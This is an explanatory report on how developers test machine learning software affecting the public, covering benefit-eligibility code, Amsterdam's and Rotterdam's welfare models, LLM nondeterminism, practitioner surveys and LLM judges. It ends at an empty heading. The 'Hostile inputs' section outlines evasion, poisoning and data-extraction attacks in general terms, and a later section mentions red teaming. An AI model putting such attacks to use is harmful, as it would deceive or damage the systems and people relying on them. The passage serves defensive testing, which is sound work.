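# How developers think about testing, guarantees and responsibility for machine learning software that affects the public

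## How learned software differs from written code

Machine learning software has at least one part that gets its behaviour from training on data. This learned component can be a small statistical model that scores forms, or a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply. Ordinary code usually gathers its inputs and acts on its outputs. Practitioners, the people who build, test, manage or ship such software, took most of their ideas about quality from ordinary programming, where a developer can read the rules, compare them with what the program ought to do, and repair the line that is wrong. A learned component has no such line to repair, because its behaviour depends on numbers, sometimes billions of them, that a training procedure set.

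A program that screens applications for a public benefit makes the difference concrete, because public bodies have built it both ways.

### The screener as written rules

Some laws are already nearly programs. *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a testing tool for legal code, names three areas where the law defines a computation: taxes, civil servants' pay and eligibility for social benefits. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) trace the idea of treating law as a program to 1986, when Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act written as a logic program.

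*Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language for legal texts. Its developers used it to turn 27 articles of the French Social Security Code on family benefits into a program of about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. The program counts the dependent children, sets a base amount from household income and place of residence, adjusts it for shared custody, and then handles edge cases such as a child exactly at the age limit.

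The statute's articles supply most, but not all, of the specification, which states what a program must do precisely enough to check the program against it. In interviews, staff at a French administration told the Catala team that lawyers first turned the statute into a written specification, that programmers often found it ambiguous, and that the two sides then spent hours on the telephone. Such a dispute can still be resolved, because a lawyer can settle what an article means and a programmer can change the matching line of code.

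The team also compared their program with the state's official benefits simulator. The answers agreed for the households they could run through both. The simulator did not handle children in the care of social services, so they read the source code of OpenFisca, the open software project behind it. They found that the code wrongly applied an income cap to single-child families in overseas territories, an error their test cases had missed. OpenFisca's developers corrected it.

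### Testing and proof

Testers run a program on chosen inputs and judge the outputs. To do this they need a test oracle, which is a known answer, a rule, a person, or anything else they can use to decide whether an output is right. Often no oracle is available. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" programs. The problem is severe for benefits and tax software, because an expert may need hours to work out the right answer for one complicated household.

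One way to test software when the correct outputs aren't known is to write a second version and compare the results. Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website predicts whether households are eligible for five benefits. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) describes how two other researchers, Escher and Banovic, built their own screener from the state's eligibility handbook, generated test households from census data, and looked for disagreements. For subsidised child care, the website predicted "ineligible" for every household, though at least 4.6% of them were potentially eligible. This method depends on the second program being right, and two teams can misread the same handbook in the same way. Tizpaz-Niari and his co-authors prefer to compare related cases. Even if nobody knows the correct tax for a given couple, a tester can use thousands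 of invented pairs to check that a couple with a blind spouse never fares worse than an otherwise identical couple without one.

Testing always leaves some households untried. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tested. Such proofs are sometimes possible for written rules. For example, a deadline one month after 31 January has to be rounded to a real date. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an analysis that can prove or disprove that the direction of rounding makes no difference to a legal program's result.

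Even for written code, proofs take a lot of work and cover little. The Catala team needed 3,500 lines of proof to check a translation step that takes about 100 lines of code, and along the way they found that the theorem they first set out to prove was false. The finished proof covers only the translation of the program. A person still has to read the program to check that it matches the statute. The team deliberately reversed an inequality sign in code for a section of US tax law and showed the code to 18 law students. After a short introduction, seven students said they could certify the code as faithful to the law, including two who had spotted the reversed sign.

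### The same screener, trained

Amsterdam's welfare office instead used a trained model to pick out applications that deserved a closer look, because no article of law defines "investigation-worthy". The city collected past investigations, labelled each according to whether the case had merited investigation, and trained the model to reproduce the labels from 15 pieces of information about the applicant. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documents and had the city run further tests on the data.

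In a system trained on labelled examples, the labels stand in for the specification. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, point out how much this differs from ordinary testing, in which a tester can work out the right answers after the program is written and independently of whoever wrote it. A trained model cannot exist until somebody has supplied the answers. Practitioners therefore keep some labelled examples, the held-out test set, out of training and use them to estimate how often the model errs. If a team finds 100 errors among 1,000 held-out applications drawn at random, it can put the true error rate between roughly 8% and 12% with 95% confidence. This statistical guarantee holds only while real applications resemble the held-out ones, and it does not show which applicants the errors will affect.

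An "error" in that calculation is a disagreement with a label, and labels can be wrong. Amsterdam conceded that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. In Rotterdam, whose welfare model Lighthouse Reports examined earlier, the label "fraud" covered accidental breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. A held-out test set drawn from the same files has the same faults, so a model that has learned them will still score well. Liem and Panichella looked for this problem in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They ran four respected image models on 50,000 pictures and found 2,269 (4.5%) where none of the models included the official label in its top five guesses. This doesn't prove the labels were wrong, because all four models could be making the same mistake. But ImageNet had separate categories for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "palace" and "castle",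 which a model could not learn to tell apart reliably however much it was trained.

Amsterdam's training data also differed from the applications the city received. More than half of the training examples were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of the benefit population. Suppose a model catches 80% of problem cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Its flags would be correct 80% of the time if half of the applications were problem cases, but only about 23% of the time if 7% were. Raising the threshold for flagging an application can offset this, but only if someone notices the mismatch.

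Repairs to written code and learned models also differ in how far their effects spread. Adding the missing exception to OpenFisca affected the families it covers. Retraining adjusts the whole model at once and can change results unrelated to the fault that prompted it. Amsterdam's first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as applicants of Western nationality. The team gave some training examples more weight and others less, then retrained the model, and the gap nearly disappeared. But full-time parents, whom nobody had been trying to affect, fared worse relative to everyone else than they had before.

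The city then tried the model on live applications between June and August 2023. Before the pilot ended, it had promised in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model would treat people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and select better than staff. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also no more effective than the caseworkers. The city shelved it that November. Retraining alone may not explain the reversal, because the applicants were new and the threshold was probably too low, so the change for parents is clearer evidence of the effect of retraining.

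### The screener as a language model

A newer design uses a language model to check case files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the main US food benefit. A caseworker makes a preliminary decision, the model checks the file against the state's written instructions, and a person reviews whatever it flags before any money goes out. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags are correct, which has not been tested on real case files. This design uses written rules again, but the model processes them as text, and nothing guarantees that it will apply them the way a computer executes a line of code.

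Learned software may also give different answers to the same input. Amsterdam's model returned one score for one set of inputs, but a language model builds its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece according to calculated probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest piece, so identical requests should get identical replies. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The replies differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. Batch size alters the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally changes which piece the model chooses. When the engineers rewrote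 the arithmetic to be independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* confirms that batch size affects the output, as do the number and type of processors.

A model can give different answers to the same question, and this matters more when the decision is close. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 cases that had split US appeal judges two to one and gave each one to three models 20 times at temperature zero. Depending on the model, the answer about who should win changed between runs in 10.6% to 50.4% of cases. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound reasoning in any of them; the answers differed in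 how they weighed the arguments. Those models are now old, and the questions were chosen to be hard. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) asked 13 models the same questions three times, and the models gave identical answers to between 92.3% and 100% of them. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found two recent models almost perfectly consistent over ten runs and a third, GPT-5.4-mini, clearly less so. A team can now choose a model for its repeatability, but it has to test for it.

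Software can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In March 2026, Simpson and his co-authors gave Claude Opus 4.6 seven eligibility problems with nested exceptions, ten times each. Their company sells a rule engine, so it has an interest in the result. The model got none of the 70 right. By April it was solving most of them, under the same model name and without any announcement. A team that had tested the service in March would by then have been running something it had not tested.

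### Users, buyers and affected persons

The people who build, buy, use or are affected by a screener want different things from it. In Rotterdam, the consultancy Accenture helped build the model, the city bought and ran it, and officials used its ranked list to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The recipients never used the software, and most did not know it existed. They are affected persons, meaning people who bear the consequences of a system's output whether or not they use the system. The roles can overlap, as when a Pennsylvania family consults "Do I Qualify?" about its own child care. When the buyer is not the affected person, the buyer decides what counts as good enough while someone else bears the consequences of mistakes. Competition does not reliably correct for this. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) notes that agencies often contract out benefits technology, and that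 few firms can work with governments' ageing systems, so there is little market pressure to compete on performance.

### How researchers study what developers think

Most evidence about practitioners' attitudes comes from interviews and surveys. Interviews reveal reasons and context, but only from a few dozen volunteers, who may be cautious about discussing their employers and may describe themselves too favorably. Surveys reach hundreds of people but rely on fixed questions, and the answers depend heavily on who replies. Researchers can also inspect code repositories, which store programs and the history of changes to them. Repositories show what developers did but seldom why, and the public ones leave out most commercial work.

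*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive review of this research. Published in August 2026, it covers 161 peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to August 2025 on how companies handle fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go, and two ran controlled experiments. Nine studies had participants from Asia. The reviewers excluded studies without human participants, such as those based only on code, and studies confined to public-sector developers, such as a team like Amsterdam's. All nine reviewers had published studies of this kind themselves.

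The reviewers also found little research on generative AI. Most of the studies concern older predictive models, like those Amsterdam and Rotterdam used, and the reviewers are unsure whether the findings apply to teams building on language models.

In four surveys in the collection, practitioners ranked their concerns, and privacy came first each time. Fairness and transparency were among the higher priorities in two of the surveys, but ranked below reliability, safety and accountability in the other two. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling and context. This explanation is plausible, and it means that no single survey can be taken to represent developers in general.

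A harder problem is that stated attitudes and practice can differ. The reviewers report that practitioners who recognise a value in principle do not always give it priority in their daily work, and because only three studies observed that work, the size of the gap is unknown. Code is not reliable evidence of practice either. Rotterdam's repository contained a script to check whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The city's handbook for its data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it.

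## Testing a trained model before release

Rotterdam's data scientists never ran the script that would have tested how their model treated different groups of people. Before releasing a classifier, a predictor or a vision model, a team can also test the data, the model's accuracy, its response to altered or hostile inputs, and the code around it. *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and three other Google engineers, lists 28 such tests and monitoring tasks, drawn from their experience with working systems. The engineers began with the problem that nobody can say in advance exactly what a given model should predict, though a team can still check its data and the surrounding code. Interviews, surveys and studies of code suggest that most teams do some of this testing and otherwise rely heavily on accuracy.

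### Checking the data

Seven of Google's tests concern data. The first is to write down rules for each input, such as that an applicant's age must be a whole number between 18 and 110, so that a program can reject records that break them. *What's your ML Test Score?* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the checklist, lists several more. The team should know how the values of each input are distributed and how each input relates to the outcome, and should confirm that the model uses nothing the team has ruled unsuitable. These checks are easy to repeat and catch errors such as a column that has switched from monthly to yearly income, but they can't show whether the labels are right.

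Practitioners agree that data cause much of the trouble. For *What is Software Quality for AI Engineers?* (2022), Golendukhina, Lenarduzzi and Felderer interviewed people at ten small Austrian companies in spring 2021. Eight named data handling as their biggest problem, including poor labels, badly composed datasets and the work of preparing data. One said preparation and cleaning took 80% of the effort.

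A fault in the data can also make a model look better than it is. Wan, Xia and colleagues, in *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, interviewed 14 developers at three companies in Hangzhou, China. One described a junior colleague whose model scored 99% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Many of the test examples were also in the training data. Another developer described a client who supplied a test set with the anomalies already labelled. The team did not know how many anomalies the client had missed, so when the model flagged an unlabelled case, they could not tell whether it was a false alarm or a real anomaly. A third suggested running a deliberately crude method, such as random guessing, on the same test set, because a good result would probably mean something was wrong with the data.

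### Accuracy on held-out examples

Testers usually break down the error rate on the held-out test set with a confusion matrix, a table of true categories against predicted ones. It shows, for example, how many kitchens the model labeled as dining rooms.

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) showed 18 practitioners a model's accuracy, its confusion matrix and some sample pictures, and asked whether the model was fit to release. In the invented scenario, the model was meant to tell blind people which room of a house they were in, and an intern had trained it on pictures from a web search. The researchers had planted faults, one of which was that the training pictures were bright and professional, while users would take theirs at home with ordinary cameras. Another was that every living room had a television and no other room did, so the model could have learned to recognise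 televisions rather than living rooms.

Most participants began with wrong predictions and focused on the most frequent ones. They disagreed about how accurate the model had to be. One wanted more than 95% accuracy because blind people's safety was at stake, and another wanted as much accuracy as possible. Others would have compared its accuracy with that of existing models or with how often people disagree about such pictures, or would have let the client decide. None could say precisely how to weigh one type of failure against another. In an hour's conversation about an imaginary model, people say what comes to mind first, and a real team would have longer to think. But three-quarters of the more experienced participants raised the possibility of hidden faults only when the interviewer prompted them.

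Pass marks in real projects can be just as arbitrary. Developers in the Hangzhou interviews said that a target score often replaces a description of what the software should do. Some targets came from user studies, and others from a business manager's decision, which one developer called a "captain's call". Nobody knew whether the model could reach the target until training had finished.

### What a clean test run proves

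Suppose a model passes every test. Let p be its true failure rate, and suppose that the n test cases are independent draws from the cases it will meet in use. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty runs of n tests would have no failures. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

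A team whose model passes all 3,000 of its tests can rule out failure rates above about 0.1%, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the team cannot tell from these tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%. The model would have to pass about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. If an expert takes five minutes to label a case, labeling 3,000 cases takes 250 hours and labeling three million takes 250,000 hours.

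The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose a team tests a model on 3,000 frames from 30 videos. If the model either succeeds on every frame of a video or fails on every frame, the team effectively has 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Choosing a model by its test results can make it look more reliable than it is. If twenty candidate models each fail 0.1% of the time, each has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. The team would then release a model that is no better than the others. Using a fresh test set for the final check prevents this, provided the team has enough labeled data. Overlap between training and test data also inflates test results, because the model has already been trained on some of the answers.

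Test cases can also be independent of each other but unlike the data the model will handle in use. Testing a model on three thousand pictures from the web reveals little about how it will perform on photographs that blind people take at home. Developers seem to know this. Wan and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 342 people in 26 countries, 74% of them in China. Only 98 of the respondents worked on machine learning, and they were less inclined than the others to agree that good test results guarantee good performance in use. The difference was small but statistically significant. The machine learning respondents were also more likely to find collecting test data laborious.

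### Results on subgroups

A model can be right 95% of the time overall, but 96% of the time for most people and only 76% of the time for the other 5%. To discover this, a tester has to know which cases belong to the smaller group and have enough of them. If 60 of the 3,000 clean tests (2%) come from one group, the upper bound on that group's error rate is about 5%, fifty times the bound for everyone together.

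Participants in the room-recognition study mostly broke down their results by type of room, because that is what a confusion matrix shows. Breaking them down by kind of home would have required extra information about each picture. One participant pointed out that what people call a dining room varies between cultures. Another said unfairness was not a concern in this case, but the researchers doubted this because homes look different in different parts of the world.

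Developers don't often write tests for bias and fairness into their code. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024) read the test files of 11 open-source projects for *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* and sorted the tests by the property they checked. Bias and fairness accounted for 6% of the tests in recommendation systems and 3.9% in vision systems. Developers more often tested whether results were correct and consistent and whether the code was efficient. Eleven projects are too few to generalise from, and a company may well examine subgroups in a separate analysis outside its test files.

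### Changed inputs

A tester can darken a photograph of a kitchen, rotate it slightly and check that the model still labels it "kitchen". This is metamorphic testing, the same approach as comparing paired households in tax software, and it needs no new labels. It shows whether a model depends on details that shouldn't matter, but not whether its answers are right, since a model that labelled every picture "kitchen" would pass.

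Only two of the 18 practitioners who examined the room model worried about ordinary changes such as dark pictures on a cloudy day. Both had long experience with vision models. Several others thought the problem would not arise because they would collect representative training data.

More recent evidence supports this. In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues collected 398 active open-source projects in June 2025 and used a language model to identify the files that tested machine learning and the main kind of test in each. The model found 2,018 such files, in only 146 of the projects. Metamorphic testing was the main kind in 67 of the files, or 3.3%, although researchers have studied it more than any other answer to the oracle problem.

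These counts are rough. The researchers checked a sample of the model's sorting by hand and found that about three in ten of the files it had accepted were not machine learning tests, and that it had missed about a fifth of the real ones. The model's label for the main kind of test in a file matched the researchers' label exactly in 17 of 35 files, though many of the mismatches were matters of interpretation. Errors on this scale could easily move a category by a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to hide a very common technique.

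### Hostile inputs

Average accuracy is a poor guide when an attacker chooses inputs to cause mistakes. In an evasion attack, the attacker finds the features that most influence the model's answer and alters them slightly, so that the model gets the answer wrong but a person may not notice the change. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. Other attacks extract private training data by sending the model many queries. Such attacks also happen outside laboratories. Criminals have impersonated customers of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, by fooling its face recognition.

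A tester can run a known attack against the team's own model and count how often it works. Any success exposes a weakness, but a model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Attackers who took a defence into account have often defeated it, even when it had stopped known attacks.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing platform Upwork and asked them why companies so rarely defend their models. Nearly half had not known about attacks on models, and only one had deliberately tested a model against them. Others tried to break their models by hand, but they tested odd formats and extreme numbers rather than the small, calculated changes an attacker would make.

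The interviewees gave practical reasons. Clients and managers hadn't asked for such tests, their courses had seldom covered them, and projects were short. A defence contractor, the only participant whose assignments had included the problem, said adequate protection takes three or four very expensive specialists. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and one participant said a bank would not accept this because it would lose money. Several thought the job belonged to someone else, such as the security staff, the web developers or the company's owner.

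Some of the neglect may be sensible. An outsider has little chance to attack a sales forecast that never leaves the company. But a team can make that judgement only if it understands the threat, and some did not. An attacker can construct misleading inputs just by sending queries to a model and studying the replies. One participant, whose company offered its models to customers over the internet, believed instead that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems.

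Like the interviews, the studies of code found little testing for security. In the 11 projects that Openja and colleagues examined, security and privacy accounted for at most 2% of what developers tested in any type of system. Of the 2,018 files from 2025, only one was mainly about attacks.

Practitioners describe their own testing quite differently. In August 2025 Cannavale and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners, and 59 said they tested models against attacks at least once a month. The difference doesn't show that they were exaggerating, because they were not the people who wrote the code, and a security team may keep its attacks out of the project's test files. Nearly half of the projects with test files were general-purpose tools for data science, which have no particular model to attack. The researchers had also screened out 170 other people who lacked knowledge or experience, so the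 respondents already knew something about testing. Still, some of the 59 may have meant something milder. A few of Mink and colleagues' interviewees confused attacks on models with "generative adversarial networks", a similarly named technique for producing artificial data. The 2025 survey did, however, include a short description of each kind of test.

### The code around the model

The most common test in the 2025 collection was the smoke test, which checks that a program runs without crashing and does roughly what it should. It was the main kind of test in 933 files, or 46%. A typical one, from the chemistry library DeepChem, trains a model on a tiny dataset and requires a score of at least 0.9 on the same data. A model that cannot memorise even a few examples probably has a broken training procedure, so this is a reasonable test of the code, though it would be worthless as an estimate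 of accuracy. Another project's test checks that the numbers inside the model change after one step of training.

Randomness and rounding complicate these tests, since two correct runs may give slightly different results. Developers therefore accept any result within a set distance of the expected one. If the distance is too small, correct runs fail the test, and if it is too large, faults go undetected. Some developers avoid the difficulty by fixing the random choices in advance, although one of the Hangzhou interviewees warned that this can slow training.

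The most damaging faults in this part of the system may not change the accuracy score. Google's checklist includes a test that the inputs are the same in training and in use. If separate programs prepare the training data and the live data, a difference between them can spoil every live prediction, while the score on the held-out test, which uses the training version, is still excellent. Changes also affect other components in ways that are hard to predict. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, gathered 87 survey responses and interviewed seven senior practitioners at well-known technology companies. The two main problems they found in running tests were that components depend on one another and that a new version of a model can perform worse than the old one. Four of the ten Austrian companies complained of unstable software frameworks, and some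 dealt with this by staying on one version.

In the survey that followed the Hangzhou interviews, machine learning teams reported using automated testing tools more than other teams did, the opposite of what the interviewees had believed. But people who built machine learning frameworks and tools were much more likely to report using automated testing tools than people who built applications. Open-source code contains many frameworks and tools, so evidence from it may make the testing of finished products look more thorough than it is.

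### Why accuracy so often settles the matter

Accuracy is convenient to measure because a team that has trained a classifier already has labelled examples and can hold some back for testing. Testing on a new population requires new labels, and testing against attacks requires expertise. In the 2025 survey, 78 of the 100 practitioners agreed that thorough testing takes too much computing, and 77 agreed that they lack a clear and reliable way to tell whether an output is right. In written comments, practitioners mentioned the hours developers spend building tests and the scarcity of good reference data.

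Specialised testing tools have not solved this. Forty respondents preferred to write their own checks with tools they already used, 36 said the specialised tools did not fit their way of working, and 30 said those tools were too much work to integrate. Only 18 said they knew of no suitable tool, so publicising the tools more would probably change little.

An accuracy figure is also easy to give to a manager. One respondent complained of pressure from people who expect a clear pass or fail, and another complained of having to explain to other developers why tests of a model are less predictable than their own tests. If a project began with a target score, reaching it looks like finishing the job. Li and colleagues found that teams judge results mainly by such measures and partly from experience.

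Some practitioners defend relying on accuracy on principle. One participant in the room-recognition study stopped examining which parts of a picture a model relied on once its accuracy reached 99.9%. A few others argued that it doesn't matter if a model recognises living rooms by their televisions, as long as it identifies the rooms correctly. They would test the model on new pictures like those it will be used on, and check for reliance on the wrong features only if the errors increased. This is a sound way to estimate the average error rate, and it would have exposed the planted faults, but it requires those new pictures. Balayn and colleagues point out that contracts or privacy rules can prevent a team from collecting them. The team then has only its original test set, in which every living room has a television.

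## Testing products built on language models

A question to a benefits chatbot has many good answers, unlike a photograph of a kitchen, which has one right label. Correct replies may have no sentences in common, and a correct reply may still be confusing or leave out a deadline. The team has no labelled answers to compare replies with, so it has to decide what makes a reply good before it can count the good ones. Most teams rent a model from a provider instead of training it, and steer it with a prompt, the written instructions sent with each request. Many add a search step that fetches documents for the model to use. Teams have to test the whole combination, and retest it whenever a part changes.

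### Arguments over what counts as a bug

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied how product teams at Microsoft test products built on language models. They interviewed 26 managers, engineers, data scientists and researchers, then emailed a survey to 12,878 people. They couldn't tell who worked on language models, so they wrote to anyone who had contributed to a code repository that used one. Under 3% responded, and 182 of the 332 responses concerned language models. Four of the six authors worked at Microsoft Research. With so few replies, the survey's percentages may not represent the company as a whole.

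One interviewee said the hardest thing was answering "What is a bug?", which started many arguments. In ordinary software a bug is a departure from the specification, but these teams often had no specification. In the survey, 29.6% reported this problem, 36.7% had trouble deciding which answers were correct because the judgement was subjective, and 46.5% said teams chose their measures ad hoc. Engineers and data scientists also disagreed about what a failed test meant. One interviewee was content with a test set that produced 63 failures, because it showed the limits of the system, but found that engineers wanted every test to pass.

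Manual testing was the most common complaint, reported by 76.6% of respondents, and 36.3% agreed that many teams lack proper ways to evaluate their products or use them inconsistently. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) later wrote that only 36.3% of the Microsoft teams have proper evaluation mechanisms and that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing. The original table supports neither statement, because it gives the share of respondents who reported each problem, not the share of teams with proper mechanisms or the effort spent on manual testing.

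### From a vague quality to a pass mark

van der Maden and colleagues' own evidence comes from interviews with 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Their employers ranged from firms of fewer than five people to large corporations, in fields including health care, law and education. The researchers distinguish three decisions that are easy to run together: which quality to judge, how to measure it, and what score is good enough.

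A team testing a benefits chatbot might start from "helpful", which nobody can check, and narrow it to "gives the correct deadline whenever there is one". The team could then measure the share of test questions for which the reply contains the right date, and set the pass mark at 98%. Interviewees described similar work. One team defined "appropriate" as a tone and persona that suited the context. Another met to find out why its members disagreed and learned that they were talking about different things. The team settled on "groundedness", meaning that the customer's documents support the answer, because it was the option the product managers rejected least.

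Next the team needs examples. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early on, when each change to the product tends to have a large effect. A task is good enough to keep if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The guide also advises including cases where the product should *not* do something, since a team that tests only whether its chatbot searches when it should may end up with one that searches constantly. Real examples can be hard to get. At Microsoft, privacy rules kept developers from reading customers' conversations, and 42.1% of respondents said they depended on synthetic test data, which language models often wrote.

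Someone or something then has to grade the replies. Ordinary code can check that a formula is valid or that a date appears. Some Microsoft teams also had code compare each reply with a known good answer and accept anything similar enough. This allows for different wording, but it can also accept a reply with the wrong deadline, because the rest of the reply may match the good answer. Other qualities can be judged only by reading the reply.

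The interviewees in van der Maden and colleagues' study combined several of these methods. The researchers sorted what they described into ten practices:

| Practice | Interviewees (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with subject experts | 15 |
| Turning impressions into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing measures the team can act on or explain | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
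| Getting colleagues to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Vibe checks | 12 |
| Building reusable tests and tools | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
| Documenting methods for later projects | 6 |

### What the Microsoft teams tried

Nahar and colleagues list 19 solutions that teams had adopted. For most of them the survey asked whether people had tried the technique and whether it had helped. These are the ones closest to testing before release:

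| Technique | Tried it | Tried it, not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests, including reliability | 61.0% | 0.7% |
| Inventing measures with experts | 57.0% | 2.0% |
| Combining subjective and objective measures | 54.4% | 0.7% |
| Grading with a language model | 50.6% | 3.3% |
| Agreeing a standard process within the team | 48.7% | 0.7% |
| Accepting a range of answers | 43.3% | 0.7% |
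| Automated tests of the whole product | 38.2% | 0.6% |
| Writing clear scoring rules | 33.8% | 0.7% |
| Having data scientists write tests | 33.5% | 1.4% |
| Rerunning evaluations on a schedule | 29.6% | 0.7% |

Other solutions operate outside the model or after release, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, new usage statistics, and trials on small groups of users. Nearly half of respondents (48%) had used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. An internal safety board also had to approve each language-model feature and reapprove it whenever the model changed.

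The satisfaction ratings are weak evidence that the techniques work, even though hardly anyone called one useless. "Somewhat useful" counted as satisfaction, and a team that catches more bad answers than before doesn't know how many it still misses. Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether any technique improved a product. The adoption figures are more informative. More people had tried grading with a language model than had written clear scoring rules, and fewer than a third reran their evaluations on a schedule.

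### Letting a language model do the grading

An LLM judge is a model that grades another model's output. Nine of the 12 Microsoft product teams in the interviews used one. It can grade thousands of answers overnight, but it makes mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are bad. The judge catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
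|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

This check is quite good for finding bad answers, because a person who reads only the 135 flagged answers will find 40 of the 50 bad ones. It is poor as an automatic block, because 70% of the answers it stops are good. The share of answers it flags is also a misleading score, because 13.5% are flagged but only 5% are bad.

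Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the score, using a method that statisticians developed for imperfect medical tests. The flagged answers are a mixture of bad ones the judge caught and good ones it flagged by mistake. If b is the true share of bad answers, then

0.135 = 0.80 × b + 0.10 × (1 − b)

and solving for b gives

b = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05

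A real team doesn't know the 80% and the 10%, so it has to estimate them by having people grade some of the same answers. Small errors in these estimates matter. If the judge wrongly flagged 12% of good answers instead of 10%, the same 135 flags would imply that only 2.2% of answers were bad. Suppose the team measures the judge on 100 answers known to be good and 100 known to be bad. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval for the true share of bad answers then runs from zero to about one in eight. If people instead graded 200 answers picked at random and found 10 bad, the interval would be roughly 3% to 9%. Lee and colleagues identify conditions in which a corrected judge beats human grading alone, but a mostly good product with a judge like this one does not meet them. For such a product, the judge is more useful for deciding which answers a person should read.

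Automated judges can wrongly reject answers or wrongly accept them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compares a judge with two human raters who had the official answers in front of them. The judge agreed with the raters on 88.3% of answers. It rejected 10.8% that the raters accepted, often because the answer was right but short on detail, and accepted only 0.9% that they rejected. The judge marked 62.1% of the answers correct, and the raters marked 72% correct.

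A language model that grades one kind of text reliably may not grade another reliably. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer when it graded solutions written by people. It failed when it graded solutions written by language models, which is the kind of text a product team needs to grade. The reviewer pool was small, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't measure it precisely. Agreement was highest where the scoring criteria were structured.

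Irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers, can also change a judge's verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave judges pairs of answers and asked which was better. When they swapped the order, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases. Asking one judge several times and taking a majority vote barely helped, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. The weakest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. No judge was best on all four collections of examples, so replacing the judge can change a product's score even when the product stays the same.

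By 2024, 65.6% of the Microsoft practitioners surveyed said that evaluations using language models were unreliable and often needed several attempts. One interviewee still called the technique "fantastic", and many teams combined it with human review. Nahar and colleagues were more worried about teams that used a language model where an exact test was available, for instance to decide whether generated code had valid syntax. Only three of the 19 practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used language models as judges, and another had rejected them as a "black box".

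### When the model changes

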